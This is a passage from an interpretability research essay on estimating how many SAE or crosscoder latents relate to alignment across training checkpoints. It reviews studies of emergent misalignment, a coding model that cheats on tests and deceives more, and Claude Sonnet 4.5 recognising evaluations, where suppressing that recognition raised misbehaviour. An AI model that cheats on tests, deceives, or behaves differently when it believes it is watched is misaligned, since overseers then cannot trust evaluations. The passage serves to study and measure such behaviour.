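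Crosscoders have a further drawback for estimating a relevant share, because each latent has one activation for all the checkpoints and therefore only one z-score. Multiplying the activation by the decoder norm at each checkpoint does not change the z-score, because it scales the difference and its standard error equally. One could count only the latents whose decoder norm at a checkpoint is above a threshold, such as the 0.3 that Ge and colleagues use to measure how long features last. That would detect a flattery latent that did not exist earlier, but it would miss an existing latent that only later began to fire on sycophantic responses. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that crosscoders cannot distinguish new latents from old ones that have started to fire in different situations.

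Directions change little during fine-tuning, so a single dictionary trained on a mixture of checkpoints seems the best choice there. A BatchTopK crosscoder seems better for initial training, because it can at least show when latents appear. Bayazit and colleagues found that crosscoders had more dead latents when the checkpoints were far apart, so any reported share should come with the number of latents that fire.

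### Latents that change after harmful fine-tuning

The emergent misalignment studies use the single-dictionary method. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice. They ranked latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and took the top 1,000 as candidates. They steered the model with each candidate and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment, several of which concerned sarcasm.

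The researchers again chose the cut-off for the number of candidates. Particular latents had higher average activation, but the results do not show that the number of relevant latents grew. The SAE was trained using GPT-4o's pre-training data, so it could not have contained latents for features that arose only during fine-tuning.

In one respect, these latents were more sensitive than the behavioural test. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona latent was more active and it showed more deception on other tests.

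*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure that looks more like a share. In four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, between 7% and 27% of SAE latents had a different average activation on 44 prompts after fine-tuning. The figure includes any change, however small. Fine-tuning alters activations slightly almost everywhere, so a latent that fires on the prompts will nearly always have a slightly different average afterwards. The 7% to 27% is therefore probably close to the share of latents that fired on those prompts, and would grow with more prompts.

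For each misaligned model, they fine-tuned another on good answers from the same field and compared the two, which is a better control than comparing with the original model. A latent for medical vocabulary should rise in both, so the comparison mostly cancels it out. Even so, when they read the descriptions of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, the majority had no obvious connection to alignment. These concerned things like the structure of conversations or particular tokens.

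How much a latent changed was also a poor guide to its importance. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 latents per model whose descriptions seemed relevant, and 20% of these made an aligned model misaligned when used individually for steering. The strongest produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. But a latent's rank by size of change did not correlate with its steering effect, and random latents from the same list of 200 almost never had a steering effect. A share based only on which latents changed would mostly count latents with no effect on misalignment, so it would be worth estimating a share from intervention effects as well.

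### Awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides the most relevant evidence from a commercial model. During training, the model increasingly remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic looked for related changes inside it. Anthropic trained an SAE on a checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and used it to compare an early checkpoint with the final model. It first checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and number of active latents stayed stable across checkpoints. This check is sensible, but a rare new feature could be missing from the SAE's dictionary without noticeably raising the average error.

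On several sets of prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose average activation had risen most. On one set of synthetic scenarios, a latent for "fake or suspicious content" rose most of all. Anthropic measured activations for that set only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase. But the scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so part of the increase may reflect the model's familiarity with such prompts.

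The figures are averages over all tokens, so they combine how strongly a latent fires with how often it fires. Suppose a latent fires on 2% of tokens, with an average activation of 5 on those tokens. Its average over all tokens is 0.10, which would double if it fired on 4% of tokens at the same strength, or on 2% at twice the strength. The system card does not separate strength from frequency or count how many latents became relevant. Anthropic suggests that the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition then became more salient. If so, the relevant share might hardly have changed, while an estimate sensitive to effect strength would have risen.

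The comparison sets show why controls are necessary. Activations changed little on ordinary documents but a lot on random chat questions, mostly in latents for conversation formatting. Even on the tempting scenarios, the ten latents that rose most included some for word fragments and JavaScript code. On prompts designed to test sycophancy, latents for factual explanation rose as the model became less sycophantic, so any report should give the sign of each effect.

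Anthropic also tested whether the latents affected behaviour. On the synthetic scenarios, the final model said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved in 100 trials. Steering it away from directions associated with tests or fiction made it say this less often, and some directions also raised the rate of misbehaviour, to at most 8% or 9%. Steering with ten random latents never caused misbehaviour. So at least some of these representations influence behaviour, but the effect was absent on one of the other test sets, and natural variation in the four main latents predicted misbehaviour only weakly.

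A latent can become more active on test prompts without becoming more relevant to being tested. A latent for fiction, for example, might rise equally on realistic prompts. To settle this, one could run the matched design for awareness of being tested at both checkpoints, then subtract each latent's early difference between the test and real-use versions from its late one. A latent that rose equally on both versions would contribute nothing. Recording how often each latent fires, and how strongly when it does, would separate the remaining explanations.

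Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) mentions that the later system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, which is a step towards this design. The same update describes SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation instead of on single tokens. A judge model preferred their latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for telling turns apart (74% against 95%). Such latents might suit sycophancy or awareness of being tested, which usually extend over many tokens. Their shares would not be comparable with those from ordinary SAEs, so a developer would have to choose one kind of SAE before the model's training starts and use it throughout.
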